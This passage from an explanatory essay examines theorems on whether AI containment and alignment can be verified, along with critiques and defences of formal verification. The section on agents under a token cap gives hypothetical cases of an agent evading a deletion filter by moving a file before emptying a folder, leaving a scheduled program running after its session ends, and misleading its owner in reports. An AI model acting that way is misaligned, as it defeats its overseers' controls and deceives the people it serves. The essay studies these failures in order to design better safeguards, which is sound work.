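The definition of containment requires a control strategy to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem shows that no procedure can do both for all programs. A strategy that allows only runs it has proved harmless will stop every harmful run, but it will also block some harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues expect that, at best, we will have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound verifier can avoid the most serious error, accepting a harmful machine, because it errs only by refusing safe ones. Those refusals can exclude useful systems. Refusing every system would be perfectly safe but would give up all the benefits, as would sealing an AI in a metal cage, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss. The theorem doesn't address how many useful systems a sound verifier would accept,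 and that question remains open.

Builders can improve the odds of a guarantee by choosing systems that are easy to verify. They can avoid programs like busy beavers, which are the worst case for their size. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that judging a superintelligence must be harder than identifying busy beavers because its program is much larger, but a larger program can be easier to verify if it is designed to be.

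Preventing harm can also be easier than predicting it. The program in step 3 runs T and then performs the harmful operation. Even if nobody knows whether T halts, a monitor can always prevent the harm by blocking the operation when the program requests it. This works for any safety property whose violation a monitor can recognise just before it happens, such as a rule against deleting files outside a folder. It fails if no single action looks harmful. For example, an order for a common chemical may be dangerous only in combination with three other orders.

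### Does Rice's theorem apply to AI systems?

Alfonseca and colleagues add that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem covers only what a program computes, while intelligence also depends on how the program computes it. A version of ChatGPT that took a year to write each reply could give the same answers as the ordinary one, but few people would call it equally intelligent.

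Fox makes a similar point about containment. A machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then output something harmless. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret, so containment depends on more than the output. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable, and that it may be.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the direct argument from halting still works. We can modify any program so that it runs in an encoding in which the secret cannot appear, then writes the secret on the tape if it halts. The modified program leaks the secret exactly when the original halts, so Fox's stricter kind of containment is also undecidable for arbitrary programs.

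Fox conjectures that a machine counts as intelligent only if it answers within some computable time limit, but such a limit does not make its behaviour decidable. Suppose a program receives a text of n letters, runs another program T for n steps, and outputs a secret if T has stopped by then and "hello" otherwise. The program always finishes quickly, and some input makes it output the secret if and only if T halts. Whether such an input exists becomes decidable only when the length of the input is also limited.

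One of Fox's proofs also confuses having a separate algorithm for each program size with having one algorithm for all sizes. It tries to show that, for machines with n states, no algorithm can decide which of them halt on every input. It assumes that a decider exists for each n, then uses a single program that takes n as part of its input. But each n can have its own decider without there being a single program that works for every n. If the number of tape symbols is also limited, a finite table decides the question for each n. Fox wanted an example of an undecidable property that depends on more than what a program computes, and "halts on every input and has an even number of states" is one.

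### What the defenders answer

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour. But, as with the halting problem, such a result doesn't identify which facts about a particular system can't be proved.

The most detailed recent defence comes from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. It concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, and then gives three reasons why this is not enough:

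- The search may be hopelessly long. In the worst case, checking even one finite system is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.
- A verdict on one finite system does not carry over to others. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Computers of every possible size are structures of this kind.
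- A system that rewrites itself keeps turning into a different system. If a rewriting rule makes some safe programs unsafe (and meets two technical conditions), no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety.

The first two reasons concern general methods. Showing that the heating controller is safe on computers of any size requires proving one statement, that it only accepts settings from 15 to 25 degrees, and the proof does not depend on the computer's size.

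The third does not imply, as Gumbau Mezquita concludes, that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. Suppose the rewriting rule adds 2 to every number a program outputs, and a program is "safe" if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 100. The theorem applies to this rule, because a program that always outputs 98 is safe now and unsafe after one rewrite. But a program that always outputs 1 will output 3 after one rewrite, then 5, then 7. It changes at every rewrite and stays safe forever, because its output is always odd.

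Gumbau Mezquita also considers having one AI supervise another, a third supervise the second, and so on. The argument is that a supervisor weaker than the system below it will miss some violations, and one strong enough to catch them can't itself be verified. The first claim assumes that a verifier can only look at a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. This is true of testing, and for every such verifier, some system behaves well on the inputs it tests and no others. But a proof checker reads the code, and one proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The checker can also be a small fixed program, so it doesn't need another AI to supervise it.

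If a new version starts working before its check is complete, it acts for a while without a certificate. The owner can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the check ends, though this delays the switch somewhat.

The defenders have a stronger argument when they discuss how developers build AI today. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if we had to control a highly intelligent machine handed to us as a black box, "we would be toast", but that fortunately we decide what to build. Fox replies that this is true in theory, but that many of today's models are already black boxes, and future ones may be so inscrutable that they might as well have come from outer space. Training sets billions of numbers by trial and error, and nothing in the process favours numbers that are easy to verify. A company that refused to deploy anything unverified might have no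 competitive product. These are engineering and economic problems, and they would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can verify every AI system and propose to build verifiable ones from the start. They call a system aligned if each of its outputs passes a *judge*, a program that reads the input and the output and returns true or false. If we start with a few models that provably have a desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it, every one of the infinitely many systems we can build this way also has the property.

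This works well for halting. One layer of a typical neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so a network of ten such layers also performs a fixed number and always halts.

Other properties can hold for each part but fail when we combine the parts. Suppose one program reads a confidential file but sends nothing, and another emails any text it receives but reads no files. Neither can leak the file alone, but together they can. The builder therefore has to find a property that still holds after the parts are combined. For example, the builder could mark confidential text and prove that no part passes marked text to the network.

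Melo and colleagues value halting because it makes alignment decidable, though they say it doesn't make a system aligned. Strictly, decidability also requires inputs of limited length, which they assume for neural networks. The program that runs T for n steps halts on every input, but no algorithm can decide for every T whether the program ever reveals its secret. If inputs are L bits long, one can try all 2^L of them. But for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try.

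Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge examines each output the system computes, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a harmless default instead. Every returned output then passes the judge, and nobody has to examine the other 10^5,000 cases. The system must halt, because the judge cannot examine an output that never arrives, and the judge must halt too.

Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that penalises time spent, so that after some point no reward outweighs the penalty for continuing. This guarantees halting only if the system pursues that goal and calculates correctly. Another option they list, a counter that switches the system off, needs neither assumption.

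The filter is only as good as its judge. Melo and colleagues describe defining the judge as the main practical difficulty, but they assume that someone has already solved it.

### A language model with a token cap

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token takes a fixed series of calculations, which may get longer as the text grows but has a maximum length because the text does. If the developer also caps the number of tokens, every run ends. The number of tokens left is a ranking function, and this proof of termination works for any model, however opaque.

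Most AI agents run the model in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Melo and colleagues point out that this loop can run for ever even if every call to the model halts. A command might also never finish. Limiting the number of rounds and the time per round solves both problems. If each round takes at most ten minutes and the agent gets 100 rounds, every run ends within 17 hours.

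These limits guarantee little about what the agent does while it runs. Suppose an agent does the log cleaner's job, and a filter rejects any command that would delete a file outside the log folder. The agent could move the payroll file into the log folder and then empty the folder. Both commands would pass the filter, but the payroll file would be deleted. The agent could also schedule a program to run every night. That program would continue after the agent's run ended, and the token cap would not apply to it.

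The owner can still get a guarantee without understanding the model. If the agent runs under an account that may change files only in the log folder and may not schedule other programs, it can neither move the payroll file nor leave a program behind. The proof would be about the operating system's access rules, which are ordinary code. But this only works for harms that access rules can describe. An agent that writes reports for the owner could mislead them without breaking any access rule.

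### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem concerns what a reliable AI system can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve, with a probability above zero, every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

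They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest case uses the program described earlier, which runs a verifier on its own code, loops if the answer is "halts", and halts otherwise. An accurate verifier has to answer "don't know", so anyone who trusts the verifier can prove that the program halts.

That version requires a verifier that always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan remove this condition with a program G that never runs the verifier. G takes two inputs, a program P and a text that is supposed to record the verifier's run on P. It then does the following:

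1. It checks each step of the record. If the record is not valid, G outputs 0 and halts.
2. If the record ends in any verdict other than "P always halts", G also outputs 0 and halts.
3. If the record ends in "P always halts", G runs P on the same two inputs, puts the word "Not" in front of P's output, and halts.

If the verifier is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when P is certain to halt. But the verifier can never certify that G always halts. If it did, we could give G its own text and the record of that verdict, and G's output would have to differ from itself. Since the argument needs only one possible record, it also covers randomized verifiers.

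Another version has a time limit. For any T, there is a program that runs the verifier to check whether the program itself will halt within T steps, and halts only if the verifier outputs "no". People who trust the verifier can prove in a few lines that this program does not halt within T steps. The verifier has to output "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. A language model with a token cap would therefore fail on such a program if T were large enough.

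The result extends to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as the verifier always halts and doesn't enter such a state itself. It also holds under a weaker accuracy requirement. Whenever the verifier answers "halts" with probability p, the program's real probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". For any such verifier that always halts, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99% but on which the verifier always abstains.

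Under these strict definitions, a system that failed on one program built around its own code would lack human-level reasoning, even if it solved every other problem in the world. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and say such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The advantage also isn't unique to humans. A second AI that assumes the first is accurate can solve the problem that the first cannot, but it will have an unsolvable problem of its own. The first system cannot rely on its own accuracy in the way its users do, a restriction closely related to Löb's theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior.

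The theorem is fairly good news for someone who wants a guarantee, because it allows a system to be both accurate and trusted as long as it occasionally answers "don't know".

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, set out a research programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

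- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be less than absolute, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Undecidability is not a serious obstacle, because the verifier can reject any system for which it finds no proof.

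Andrew Dickson's main objections, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), are about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the model of the world is accurate. For the log cleaner, the model has to describe a file system, whose rules people wrote. Another case in this debate is a machine that makes DNA to order, where the model would have to predict what a new sequence does inside a human body. Nobody has such a model, and nobody could measure the state of a body precisely enough to use one, so even a procedure that solved the halting problem could not determine whether a new molecule is poisonous.

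A world model can allow for what we don't know by using cautious assumptions. For a heating controller, the proof can cover every outdoor temperature from −40 to 50 degrees, so the model does not have to predict the weather. For the DNA machine, this approach soon becomes useless, because if the model treats every unfamiliar sequence as possibly dangerous, the verifier will reject nearly all research.

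The specification raises a similar problem. Alfonseca and colleagues could assume an operation that harms humans, but a verifier needs a definition of harm. A rule such as "never make a sequence on this list" is easy to state formally but doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. Broader terms such as "harm to humans" have no agreed formal definition.

In January 2025 Nora Ammann, one of the programme's authors, replied to Dickson and other critics, stressing that the guarantees are relative to a model. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and mostly about how many important tasks have a world model and a specification good enough for a proof to be useful. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the more hopeful view with £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at its launch.

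The effort of writing proofs used to be another strong objection. The proof of seL4, the best-known verified operating system core, took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C. Results on the vericoding benchmark, which Tegmark helped to write, and the checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show that AI has since greatly reduced this effort. But Dickson mainly doubted whether AI would improve our models of the physical world in time, and making a proof easier to write does not make its assumptions true.

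Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't yet let anyone verify large neural networks themselves. Nobody knows how to state, let alone prove, that a network's billions of trained numbers will produce good advice. For now, the programme's most promising targets are network outputs whose correct behaviour people can specify, such as a piece of software or the controller for a heating system.
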